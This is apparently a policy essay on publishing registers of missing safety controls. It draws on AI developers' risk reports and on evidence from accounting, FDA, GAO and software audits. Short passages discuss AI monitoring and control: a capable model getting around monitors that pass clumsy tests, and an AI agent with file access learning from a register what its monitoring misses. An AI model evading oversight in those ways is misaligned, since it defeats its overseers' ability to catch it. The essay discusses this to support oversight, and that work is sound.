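In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of these agreements determine how much the assessors can tell the public. The table compares these terms with those of two earlier METR projects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes one, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the other.

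| Arrangement | What the reviewers can see | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of misalignment risks, published in October | Anthropic's internal August risk report | Any part of the review or all of it, though it redacted nothing |
| METR's assessment of research speed, August to October | Internal data and interviews, but Anthropic could decline requests | Any non-public information |
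| METR's team at Anthropic, from October | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, from November | What falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Confidential information, and it can ask for a delay |

Neither company can now block publication outright, but an assessor can miss a gap that lies outside the agreed scope. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

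METR's work on Anthropic's August risk report shows what access to the private version adds. The public version said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that there was more uncertainty in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the real figure was above two. METR used the private figures to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

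The public sentence was consistent with the estimate, since 1.97 is less than two. A reviewer who checked only for false statements would have passed it, but a reader who took it to mean, say, 1.5 would have underestimated the acceleration. Reviewers of gap registers also need to look for statements that are true but misleading, since "not yet enforced on all devices" is true of a control that works on only one device in a hundred.

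The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy has a threshold near that figure. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to its research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed low catastrophic risks, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra notes that Anthropic said in a securities filing the week the review appeared that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress. Cotra read METR's assessment of research speed as showing that the company had already crossed that threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November,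 Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. If a policy requires a control only above a threshold, the missing control becomes a gap on the day the company crosses it, so a vague figure can delay the gap's entry in the register.

Readers still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the assessment lasted 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but the benchmark estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR also relied on internal evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions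 made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other companies go faster. Outsiders now have to trust METR's judgement on this question instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement because METR has less reason to play down the result.

The evidence behind a gap entry should be easier to publish, because a log of refused attempts to send an unopened letter or reach a forbidden server would do little to help a competitor train a better model.

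### Are there any claims to check?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks much of the talk about verification is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that the model learned in training to do well on it.

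Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence before anyone tries to audit safety claims. Investigators should publish as much of that evidence as they can, so that readers can form their own views. Companies could then copy each other's methods, and outside scientists, who gain less from fast progress, could help set the standards. Publication would also expose weak evaluators, because readers who see only a verdict can't tell whether the evaluator investigated carefully or went easy on the company.

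A gap register supplies some of the claims Cotra finds missing. For example, "The monitor does not yet cover agents that run training jobs, and will by 1 March" is specific enough to be proved false. A tester can check it by attempting a harmless forbidden action, without waiting for researchers to settle how likely a model is to misbehave.

Cotra's argument still applies to whether the control would be enough. The tester's forbidden action may be much clumsier than anything a capable model would try, so the monitor could pass the closure test and still miss the behaviour it is meant to catch. A developer could fill a register with precise, true entries about monitors and access rights while nobody knows whether the model is trying to get around them. The register also covers only controls the company has promised or must have, so it does not answer her complaint that the claims leave out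 important questions. Delaying checks of the controls for that reason would be a mistake, but confirming every entry would not show that the AI is safe.

### New rules for auditors

Outside reviews of AI developers have so far mostly depended on an invitation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz noted in August that it had not done so for the new report. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report on risks from models used inside the company, but Kwon and Casper (2026) found in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that neither law provides an independent way to verify the reports. Regulators receive summaries of the risks without the underlying test data, and cannot reliably find out which internal systems exist. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, have inspectors on site who can see monitoring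 data as it comes in.

Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, because regulators need information that only oversight could force a company to provide. A published gap register would help a little, since a regulator could at least ask about the systems it mentions. It would not reveal any system the company left out.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, so if a control fails in early 2027, these auditors may not find out for a year or more.

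The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, should bring in auditors sooner. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore have a month before the standards arrive, which they could use to list the controls each company has already promised, try to break a random sample and record which fail. The result would be a first draft of a gap register compiled by someone other than the company.

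### When the records do not arrive

Even an auditor backed by Congress may not get the evidence it needs. In September 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on safeguards for government data, a case about data security rather than AI. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), created in January 2025 to modernise federal technology, had sent teams to many agencies or inspired teams there, and members of Congress worried about the sensitive data these teams could reach. GAO examined which systems the teams could use at six agencies and whether those agencies had enforced their own security rules.

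In an audit that lasted from March 2025 to September 2026, GAO could not fully determine what access DOGE teams had to agency systems, or whether agencies had put the necessary controls in place and the teams had followed the rules. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) explains that four agencies said their teams had access to more than 23 systems in all, but gave too little information to establish how much access. The other two did not respond to requests about which systems team members could use. Three agencies supplied only limited documents on the controls and the teams' compliance. Two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate at all, according to DiMolfetta's *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (2026).

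An enforced control needs evidence that it works. If a register lists a control as closed but the organisation will not show an auditor that evidence, the auditor should reopen the entry and record the date of the refusal. The control may still have worked, and a missing document does not show that anyone misused data. But reopening the entry gives the organisation a reason to keep the evidence ready, because withholding it no longer keeps the entry closed.

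Full evidence doesn't guarantee a repair either. In April 2026, GAO established that the DOGE team had broad access at the Treasury bureau that runs federal payment systems, and that the bureau had not fully implemented its security and privacy controls. As a result, a team member had failed to secure information properly. GAO made six recommendations. The bureau agreed with three and did not state a position on the others, and by September it had implemented none of them.

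## Does publishing a gap get it closed?

No controlled study appears to have tested whether organisations close gaps in their AI-assisted processes sooner when they publish them. Research on AI developers has mostly examined disclosure instead. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of developers' safety frameworks, notes that earlier work measures whether a developer discloses a category of information, but not whether it discloses later changes to a published document. A developer could do well on both measures without fixing anything. US agencies added some AI safeguards after listing them as missing, and Anthropic met some of its public goals, but nobody knows how much of this would have happened without a public list.

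The closest evidence comes from company accounts, medicines, government audits and software, and none of it concerns AI controls. In these fields, people record deficiencies where outsiders can read them, and researchers or auditors have counted the outcomes. Publication is rarely the only pressure to fix a deficiency. Company executives also face auditors and the law, while programmers who admit a shortcut in their code usually answer only to their colleagues.

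### Weaknesses in company accounts

A US listed company must assess its financial controls every year and disclose any material weakness, a flaw serious enough that a significant error in its accounts could go uncorrected. The accounting firm KPMG (2025) found that 279 of 3,502 annual reports filed in 2023/2024, or 8%, disclosed at least one.

That share does not show how quickly companies fix weaknesses. If it is steady, it equals the share of companies that develop a weakness each year multiplied by the number of years a weakness lasts. A steady 8% could mean that 8% of companies develop a weakness each year and take one year to fix it, or that 4% develop one each year and take two years. Some companies report the same weakness in two consecutive annual reports, so at least some take more than a year.

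A repair that a company reports may not have worked either. Imdieke (2016), in *Failed Remediation of Material Weaknesses*, examined companies that had reported fixing their weaknesses, and counted a repair as failed if the company later had to correct its accounts for that year. By this measure, 18.5% of the repairs failed. The measure is imperfect, since a broken control may never produce an error that anyone finds, a working control can miss one, and some companies that never reported a weakness also correct their accounts. Still, a failure rate of nearly one in five among repairs announced to investors is a good reason to have somebody other than the owner close an entry.

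Disclosed weaknesses are also associated with modified audit opinions, in which the auditor departs from the standard clean wording. In *Internal Control Weakness, Remediation Failure, and Audit Opinions*, Kharuddin, Zhu and Al-Farooque found that US non-financial companies that disclosed weaknesses between 2010 and 2018 were more likely to receive one. The study matched companies that were similar on other measures, but badly run companies may have problems that such matching cannot capture. A modified opinion can worry lenders, which gives executives a reason to fix weaknesses, but the head of a city benefits office does not have that incentive.

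At larger companies an auditor also gives an opinion on the controls themselves, while smaller companies publish only their own assessment. Comparing companies just above and just below the size limit could show the effect of the auditor's opinion but not the effect of publication, because both groups publish.

### Studies that drug companies still owe

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some drugs while questions about their safety or best dose remain, and the company then has further studies to do. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firm* for fiscal year 2017 distinguishes requirements, which are based on a law or regulation, from commitments, which the company has only agreed to in writing. An unfinished study is quite like a gap entry because it has an owner and a schedule, and the FDA publishes information on its progress.

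*The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) followed 614 studies that the FDA had required in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, companies had completed 54% of them, 25% were delayed or still going on, and 20% (more than 120 studies) had not begun, according to a medical blog, gutsandgrowth's *FDA Postapproval Studies* (2017).

The FDA disputed the impression this gave. According to The Rheumatologist, it replied that 88% of all such requirements were progressing on their original schedules in fiscal year 2015. The two figures can both be right because the FDA's also covers newer requirements, many with dates still years ahead. A study due to begin in 2018 is on schedule in 2015 even though no patient has enrolled.

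The benefits office could produce the same effect by accident. If three of its seven gaps were late, 57% would be on schedule. If it then found ten new gaps and gave them dates in the following year, that share would rise to 82%, although the office had closed nothing. A register should therefore also report what share of the gaps from each year have closed.

There is little evidence on penalties. The FDA can fine a company that misses its dates, but RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, searched the agency's warning letters since 2012 and found only one about these requirements, sent to Merck Sharp and Dohme over a study of two diabetes drugs. A fifth of the studies had not begun even though companies had a legal duty, a deadline and a public record, and there was little sign of punishment. Woloshin and colleagues wanted the FDA to explain why it releases companies from particular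 requirements, and to base deadlines on how long similar studies had taken. The benefits office could likewise base its deadlines on how long its engineer's past jobs took.

Comparing requirements with commitments may not show how much the legal duty matters, because the FDA does not assign studies to the two groups at random. Any difference could come from the studies themselves.

### Recommendations to government agencies

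GAO posts the status of its open recommendations in a public database and generally checks on them at least once a year, but it cannot fine an agency that ignores them. Its target is for agencies to carry out 80% of recommendations within four years. According to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report 2025*, the share was between 75% and 77% in fiscal years 2020 to 2023 and fell to 70% in 2024.

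In 2025 the figure returned to 77%, but only because GAO had begun to allow five years instead of four. GAO disclosed the change, explaining that problems now often involve several agencies and take longer to fix. By GAO's usual method, the 2024 figure covers recommendations from fiscal year 2020 after four years, and the 2025 figure covers the same recommendations after five. The increase reflects another year of work on those recommendations and does not show whether agencies are dealing with newer ones any faster.

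The percentage of gaps closed can also rise while the number still open grows. GAO keeps a public tracker of its proposals for reducing duplication and cost in government. By March 2025, Congress and the agencies had fully addressed 1,460 of 2,049 items, or 71.3%. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* reports 1,538 of 2,148 a year later, or 71.6%. Over that year, the number not fully addressed rose from 589 to 610.

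A recommendation can stay open for good reason, because auditors can be wrong and circumstances change. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) closed 26 recommendations in fiscal year 2025 without carrying them out, because it disagreed with them or they were no longer valid. *Understanding Why Federal Oversight Recommendations Stay Open* (Paul, 2026) describes unimplemented recommendations as a lost opportunity to improve government, which is often true.

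Plans of action and milestones also have deadlines, but agencies mostly keep them private. In the IRS's research unit, nearly nine in ten active entries were late. That looks much worse than the results for GAO's public lists, but a list of active entries exaggerates lateness because finished work drops off it. Suppose an office opens ten entries a month, each due within a month, and closes nine on time but takes two years to close the tenth. It meets its deadlines 90% of the time, yet about 23 of the 33 entries open on any given day are late. So we can't conclude from the IRS figure that private lists do worse than public ones.

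### Ratings that stay green

Publishing an entry can put pressure on an agency only if the entry is roughly accurate. In 2009 OMB launched the Federal IT Dashboard, a website where each agency's chief information officer rated the risk that a major technology project would miss its goals. GAO has twice compared samples of these ratings with its own assessments. The 2026 figures come from GAO's *IT Dashboard*, and most of the 2016 figures come from the news site ExecutiveGov.

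| | 2016 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings checked | 95 | 53 |
| Matched GAO's assessment | 22 (23%) | 27 (51%) |
| Showed too little risk | 60 (63%) | 24 (45%) |
| Showed too much risk | 13 (14%) | 2 (4%) |
| Not updated on time | 40 (42%) | 21 (40%) |

The ratings seem to have become more accurate, though the two samples cover different projects and GAO applied different standards for a timely update. Of the 26 remaining errors, 24 understate the risk. If errors were equally likely in either direction, the chance of at least 24 understating it would be about 1 in 190,000.

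Projects often get worse after they are rated, so an old rating will usually be too optimistic even if it was honest when given. Federal News Network's *OMB to refresh the Federal IT Dashboard* (2026) reports that officials were not updating their ratings regularly and that too many projects were rated green or yellow.

Accurate warnings did not always lead to action either. GAO had earlier recommended that OMB improve its oversight of the troubled projects the ratings identified, but OMB had not done so by October 2026. OMB had announced in April that it would retire the dashboard, which the federal chief information officer at the time called "a costly, inefficient process". *CIOs often underestimated investment risks on IT dashboard, GAO says* (Bracken, 2026) reports that five of the nine agencies that received recommendations from the new review accepted all of them. The departments of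 Commerce and Defense disagreed with theirs.

A gap entry should suffer less from this, because "an unopened draft went out from a tablet on 24 March" is harder to distort than a colour. But an entry can still go out of date, so it should include the date of its last test. The office could mark it "unknown" if nobody has repeated the test for, say, three months.

### Shortcuts that programmers admit

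Programmers sometimes leave a comment in their code admitting a shortcut, such as a function that fails when two people save a file at once. Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt. In an open-source project anyone can read the comment, and it usually carries no deadline, audit or penalty, so this is the closest of these cases to publication alone, though the readers are mostly other programmers.

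*FIXME* (2022) summarises several studies. One, of four large open-source projects, found that programmers later removed between 26.3% and 63.5% of the shortcuts they had admitted. Another put the share between 40.5% and 90.6%. A third, of 159 projects, found that the number of admitted shortcuts grew over time and that they lasted more than 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) on average.

Estimates of how many days shortcuts last are less clear. *Wait For It* (2019) gives a median of 18 to 172 days. *FIXME* reports almost the same range as an average and gives 82 to 613 days as the median. The shorter range is more likely to be the median, because a few very old shortcuts raise an average much more than a median. Either way, many shortcuts disappear within months and a minority remain for years.

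Programmers fix some kinds of admitted faults sooner than others. *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types* (2021) found that programmers removed admitted design shortcuts 1.56 times as fast as ordinary comments, and admitted defects 1.36 times as fast. This does not show that admitting a fault speeds up its repair, since an ordinary comment has no fault to repair. The programmers were slow to fix missing documentation, much like the engineers at the Cypriot company who built controls and put off the paperwork.

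A better comparison is with faults that programmers didn't have to admit. *Further Investigation of the Survivability of Code Technical Debt Items* (2020) used automatic tools to find problems in two industrial systems and 31 open-source ones. Only 23.2% of the problems lasted 100 days, so faults can disappear quickly whether or not a programmer has admitted them. But the tools also find many trivial problems, which programmers may fix while doing other work, and the projects differ from those in the other studies.

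These studies all measure when a comment or a fault disappears from the code. A programmer can delete the comment but leave the shortcut in place, which is the same mistake as closing G-1 because someone has rewritten the manual.

### Publication or everything around it?

The cases differ in what else was pushing people to act.

| Public record | Deadline | Outside check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
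| Material weaknesses | The next annual report | An auditor, at larger companies | Legal and financial |
| Postapproval studies | A schedule for each study | The FDA | Fines possible, warning letters rare |
| GAO recommendations | Usually none | GAO, about once a year | None from GAO |
| IT risk ratings | Regular updates | Occasional GAO audits | None from GAO |
| Admitted shortcuts | Usually none | Usually none | Usually none |

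Differences in results across the table may not be due to the penalties, because the rows track different kinds of work. The 54% figure is for drug studies after five or six years, and the 77% figure is for GAO recommendations after five. A clinical trial may need thousands of patients, while an agency can carry out some recommendations by issuing a memo.

None of these studies can isolate the effect of publication, because none has a comparable group of deficiencies that stayed private. A January 2019 law comes closest to a test. It requires each agency to publish, with its budget request, every public recommendation from GAO or an inspector general that has been open for a year or more. HHS's *FY 2025 Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act Report* lists 767 of them. If this extra publicity had a large effect, GAO's four-year rate should have risen, but it fell from 77% in 2020 to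 70% in 2024. This is only weak evidence that one more public list isn't enough, since GAO's recommendations were already public and the pandemic disrupted agencies in the same years.

An experiment could do better. Many city offices would each compile a private register, and a lottery would decide which of them publish it. Suppose that 60% of private gaps close within a year and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of gaps they need in each group is about

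(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 353.

In practice they would need more, because gaps in the same office share an engineer and a budget and so tend to close or stall together. An office with seven gaps could learn almost nothing about the effect from its own record.

The lottery has to choose whole offices rather than single gaps, because publicity for one gap can change the order of work without adding any time to do it, which delays other fixes. Suppose the benefits office published only the gap in its logs, and a newspaper story made the engineer start there. By the earlier figures, the logs would be fixed in week one instead of week nine, and a study of published gaps would show a large improvement. But the fixes for the attachments and the send button would each come a week later, and the total harm would rise.

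### When an open gap starts to look normal

A long public list could even slow repairs, if people get used to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this can happen in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The design allowed for no such damage, but engineers analysed each case, found reasons to think the seals would hold, and came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". It did not depend on secrecy or rule-breaking. The joint was on NASA's list of critical items, and managers discussed the damage in formal reviews.

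Each safe landing was weaker evidence for the decision to keep flying than it seemed. The shuttles had flown safely 24 times before the accident, but that record could not rule out a risk that few people would accept. If the chance of losing a shuttle is *p* on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴, which is still 5% when *p* is 12%.

At the benefits office, G-1 might stay open for a year without complaint. New caseworkers would learn in their first week that letters can go out unread. The supervisor's Monday comparison would become part of the job, and a councillor who saw the same entry in every report would stop asking about it. An unlisted gap can become normal too, but a listing looks official, so people may take it as a sign that somebody has judged the gap tolerable.

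Defenders of open lists reply, reasonably, that expiry dates and age counts help keep people from getting used to known gaps. An official has to decide again when an acceptance expires, and "open for 412 days" is harder to overlook than "in progress". But renewals can become routine too. In 1985 NASA made the space shuttle's damaged seals a formal constraint on launching, and a manager then waived it for flight after flight. The waivers became routine even though the decision came up again each time, about as often as any expiry date could require.

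Renewing an expiry date should therefore take some effort. The office could require new evidence for each renewal, such as a fresh test of the Monday comparison, and send each further request to a more senior official. The entry should also show the number of renewals.

Some evidence from software suggests that older gaps are less likely to close soon. Tool-detected problems that outlasted the first 100 days were more likely to stay for a long time. People may get used to old gaps, but a mix of easy and hard gaps could produce the same pattern. If half of an organisation's gaps are easy, with a 50% chance of closing each month, and half are hard, with a 5% chance, about 27% of all gaps close in the first month. After six months nearly all the easy ones have gone and the rate is 6%, even though nobody has become more tolerant. GAO's figures show less slowing. Agencies carried out 70% of recommendations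 within four years, which is equivalent to a steady 26% of the remaining ones each year. In the fifth year they carried out about 23% of those still open.

A gap's age can show whether it will probably stay open, but not why. A hard gap may need money or a second engineer, while one that people have stopped noticing needs someone new to look at it. When an entry passes a set age, the owner should be required to record what has prevented the repair since the last review, and someone outside the team should check whether that obstacle still exists.

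## What are the dangers of publishing gaps, and how are they limited?

Publishing a gap can do harm even if it speeds up the repair. An attacker may learn where a system is weak, and someone harmed by the gap may use the entry to prove that the organisation knew about it. Evidence from company accounts also suggests that companies that admit a weakness can fare worse than those that keep quiet.

### What an attacker could learn

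Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish the flaws they find in software. Supporters complained that vendors ignored private reports until the flaws became public. Opponents replied that publication helped attackers before users could install a fix. A common compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a deadline.

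Publishing a gap can change both how often attackers exploit it and how long it stays open. Suppose a secret gap has a 1% chance of being attacked each week and takes 26 weeks to close, for an average of 0.26 attacks. If publication triples the weekly chance, the organisation would have to close the gap in less than nine weeks to have fewer attacks on average. Nobody has shown that publication speeds up repairs to AI controls that much, or at all.

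The benefits of publishing a weakness outweigh the dangers when attackers already know about it. Attackers learn little from CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, but thousands of organisations can use it to decide what to patch. Publication also helps when the people at risk can protect themselves before the weakness is fixed. For example, an applicant who knows that the benefits office may send letters without anyone reading them first can phone to confirm an appeal deadline.

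Publishing a gap in one organisation's process helps fewer defenders than publishing a flaw in widely used software, because usually only one team can fix the gap and that team already knows about it. But a gap entry needs much less detail than a report of a software flaw, because a councillor can ask why a control is late without knowing how anyone might exploit its absence.

Many gaps involve no attacker. G-1, the send button that works on unopened drafts, does harm when a caseworker is careless or rushed. Publishing it will not make caseworkers more careless, so the office has little security reason to hide it.

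### Transluce's two kinds of flaw

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, makes a similar distinction for the flaws it finds. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026, defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible weakness that is widely considered undesirable, that malicious actors could soon use to do concrete harm, and for which a specific technical fix is feasible. The category includes ordinary software flaws and a small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks that work very broadly.

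Transluce generally reports these problems to the developer first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce will usually publish within 60 days of that report, though it may agree to wait longer if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem.

Most of what Transluce studies falls into its other category, behavioural flaws, such as flattering or deceiving users. For these, it decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the waiting period, and whether secrecy would protect the public. Secrecy may harm the public if customers could use the information to choose a safer product and attackers would gain little from it.

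A weakness that attackers can use but nobody can fix is harder to deal with, because delaying publication gains no time for a repair and publishing could help attackers indefinitely. Transluce makes an exception for information that would foreseeably do more harm than good if published, especially for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot patch the copies. A gap register needs the same exception. A benefits office should rarely have to use it, but a developer might have to keep some details about protection against biological weapons secret for years.

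Transluce may also withhold some test cases so it can check later whether a developer has fixed the whole problem. The office has a similar reason not to publish every detail of a closure test in advance, because a team that knows the exact attempts could fix only those.

### Reasons for redaction

Anthropic says it redacts its public safety roadmap to protect sensitive intellectual property and to avoid telling threat actors too much about its current protections. The risk from threat actors is a reason to withhold details of a gap from everyone outside the company. Protecting intellectual property serves Anthropic's commercial interests and is a weaker reason to hide a missing safeguard, because a competitor gains little from knowing that a safeguard is late. Anthropic does not state which reason applies to which redaction, so readers cannot judge the two kinds of redaction separately.

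California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets a better standard for the documents it requires. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets a developer redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator can later compare the two versions.

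Redaction does not protect the full register, which is valuable to anyone who steals it. Anthropic wants its central records to reveal worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI", but an AI agent with an employee's access to files might be able to learn from the register which work those records do not yet cover. AI systems should not have access to a full register that describes how they are monitored, and testers should store any sensitive evidence separately.

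### When a written gap proves knowledge

Lawyers may worry more about claimants than about attackers. If an applicant loses an appeal because of an unread letter, an entry dated 12 January is good evidence that the office knew of this risk by then. Without the entry, the office could more easily claim it hadn't known.

A US case against SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, made many security managers fear this use of their records. In 2020 the public learned that attackers had hidden malicious code in the company's updates. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. A security statement on the company's website described strong password rules and tight limits on employees' access to systems. The SEC alleged that internal presentations and messages described serious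 weaknesses in both, and that Brown knew of them.

In July 2024 the court dismissed most of the claims, including those about the company's risk warnings to investors, its press releases and blog posts, and its first reports of the attack. It also held that the legal duty to maintain "internal accounting controls" did not extend to cybersecurity. But it let the fraud claim about the website's security statement proceed against the company and Brown. At that stage the court had to assume that the SEC's factual allegations were true, so it did not decide whether the statement was false.

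No court ever did. The parties announced a settlement in principle in July 2025 but never completed it, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). On 20 November the SEC dropped the case with prejudice, so it cannot bring the same claims again. The SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) imposed no penalty, and the defendants gave up any claims against the government over the lawsuit. The SEC said in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) that its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

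American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders had feared the SEC would "weaponize" honest internal risk assessments and discourage security chiefs from writing down weaknesses. The dismissal should ease that fear, but it doesn't protect other companies from similar lawsuits.

The part of the case that survived in 2024 depended on a contradiction between the internal records and the public statement. Without the records, the statement would have been just as inaccurate but harder to disprove. If the company had corrected the website when its staff found the weaknesses, the SEC would have had no false statement after that point to sue over.

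The benefits office is therefore in most danger if it lists G-1 in a private register but tells applicants on its website that a caseworker reads every letter. On the day the office lists a gap, it should search its website, contracts and reports to the council for statements that the gap contradicts, and correct them. It could write that caseworkers must read every draft but that the software does not yet enforce this. The entry still proves that the office knew about the gap, but it also shows that the office told people, set a date and had a supervisor check letters in the meantime. A court may well regard that as more responsible than not knowing, particularly if a one-minute test of the button would have revealed the gap.

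### Claiming a control that is missing

Staying silent about a gap is also risky if the organisation has already claimed to have the control. LOGZONE, the Pentagon contractor that gave itself a perfect score, paid to settle allegations that it had done this. New state laws apply the same principle to AI developers.

SB 53 prohibits large developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether they implement and follow their published safety frameworks. Another clause covers statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Both exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

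The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes the ban and the good-faith exception in almost identical wording. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the ban among the provisions of the amended act. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private individuals cannot sue under the act, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact.

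A register can help a developer qualify for the good-faith exception. If the developer states that it monitors all internal use of its models, a successful test from the previous month gives it a reason to believe the statement, and it would have less evidence to show a court if it had never tested the monitor.

But both laws also require a large developer to comply with its own framework. If the developer states in its framework that a monitor covers every agent, but discloses in a public register that the monitor does not yet cover agents that run training jobs, it may have admitted a violation. The good-faith exception covers a developer's statements but not its failure to comply. Both states let a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a cautious lawyer could advise making the promises vaguer. A better solution is to put the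 date in the framework, for example by promising that the monitor will cover training jobs from 1 March. The missing control would then violate the framework only from that date.

Whether a company has broken a safety commitment can depend on how the commitment is worded. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3 Codex without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, thought the alleged violation especially embarrassing because, as he told Fortune, SB 53 only requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". To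 write a gap entry before the release, OpenAI would have had to state which models the safeguards covered, although the Midas Project might still have disagreed.

On 15 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on broader grounds. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. The allegations combine both legal dangers, since the state accuses the company of knowing about missing safeguards and of misleading people.

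One reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that AI companies have a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, because their statements might be judged misleading. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish a framework and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. It does not require them to publish a list of missing controls, so a company worried about misleading statements could drop a voluntary register without breaking the law.

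### Do candid companies fare worse?

The best evidence that disclosing weaknesses can harm the organisation that discloses them comes from financial accounting, where Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies to report material weaknesses. Sarah Rice, David Weber and Biyu Wu studied 659 companies that had to restate (correct) their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. Only 134 had reported weaknesses beforehand. Of the other 525, 314 acknowledged weaknesses when they restated.

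The researchers then compared the two groups' outcomes. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* reports how much more likely each outcome was for companies that had disclosed a weakness in advance.

| Outcome | Increase for companies that had disclosed |
|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | About 6% |
| Class action lawsuit | 5 to 10% |
| New chief executive or finance chief within a year | 15 to 26% |
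| New auditor | 6 to 9% |

The association does not specify whether these are percentage-point or relative increases. If 10% of the silent companies were sued, a 10% increase would mean that 20% of the candid ones were sued if it is in percentage points, but only 11% if it is relative.

The comparison allowed for the size and length of the accounting errors and for how the stock market reacted to the corrections. The pattern also held among companies with signs of intentional misreporting. In the UConn School of Business' *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), Weber attributes the pattern to managers' earlier admissions that something was wrong, which make it easier for regulators and investors to pursue a company. Investors have to show intent to win damages, and managers who reported a weakness cannot plausibly claim they were unaware of it.

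Other explanations are possible. Companies that disclosed weaknesses may have had worse controls in ways the size of the error does not reflect. A board that replaces its finance chief after a known weakness leads to false accounts may be fixing the problem rather than punishing honesty. The study also includes only companies that restated their accounts, so it leaves out any that disclosed a weakness, repaired it and never had to correct them.

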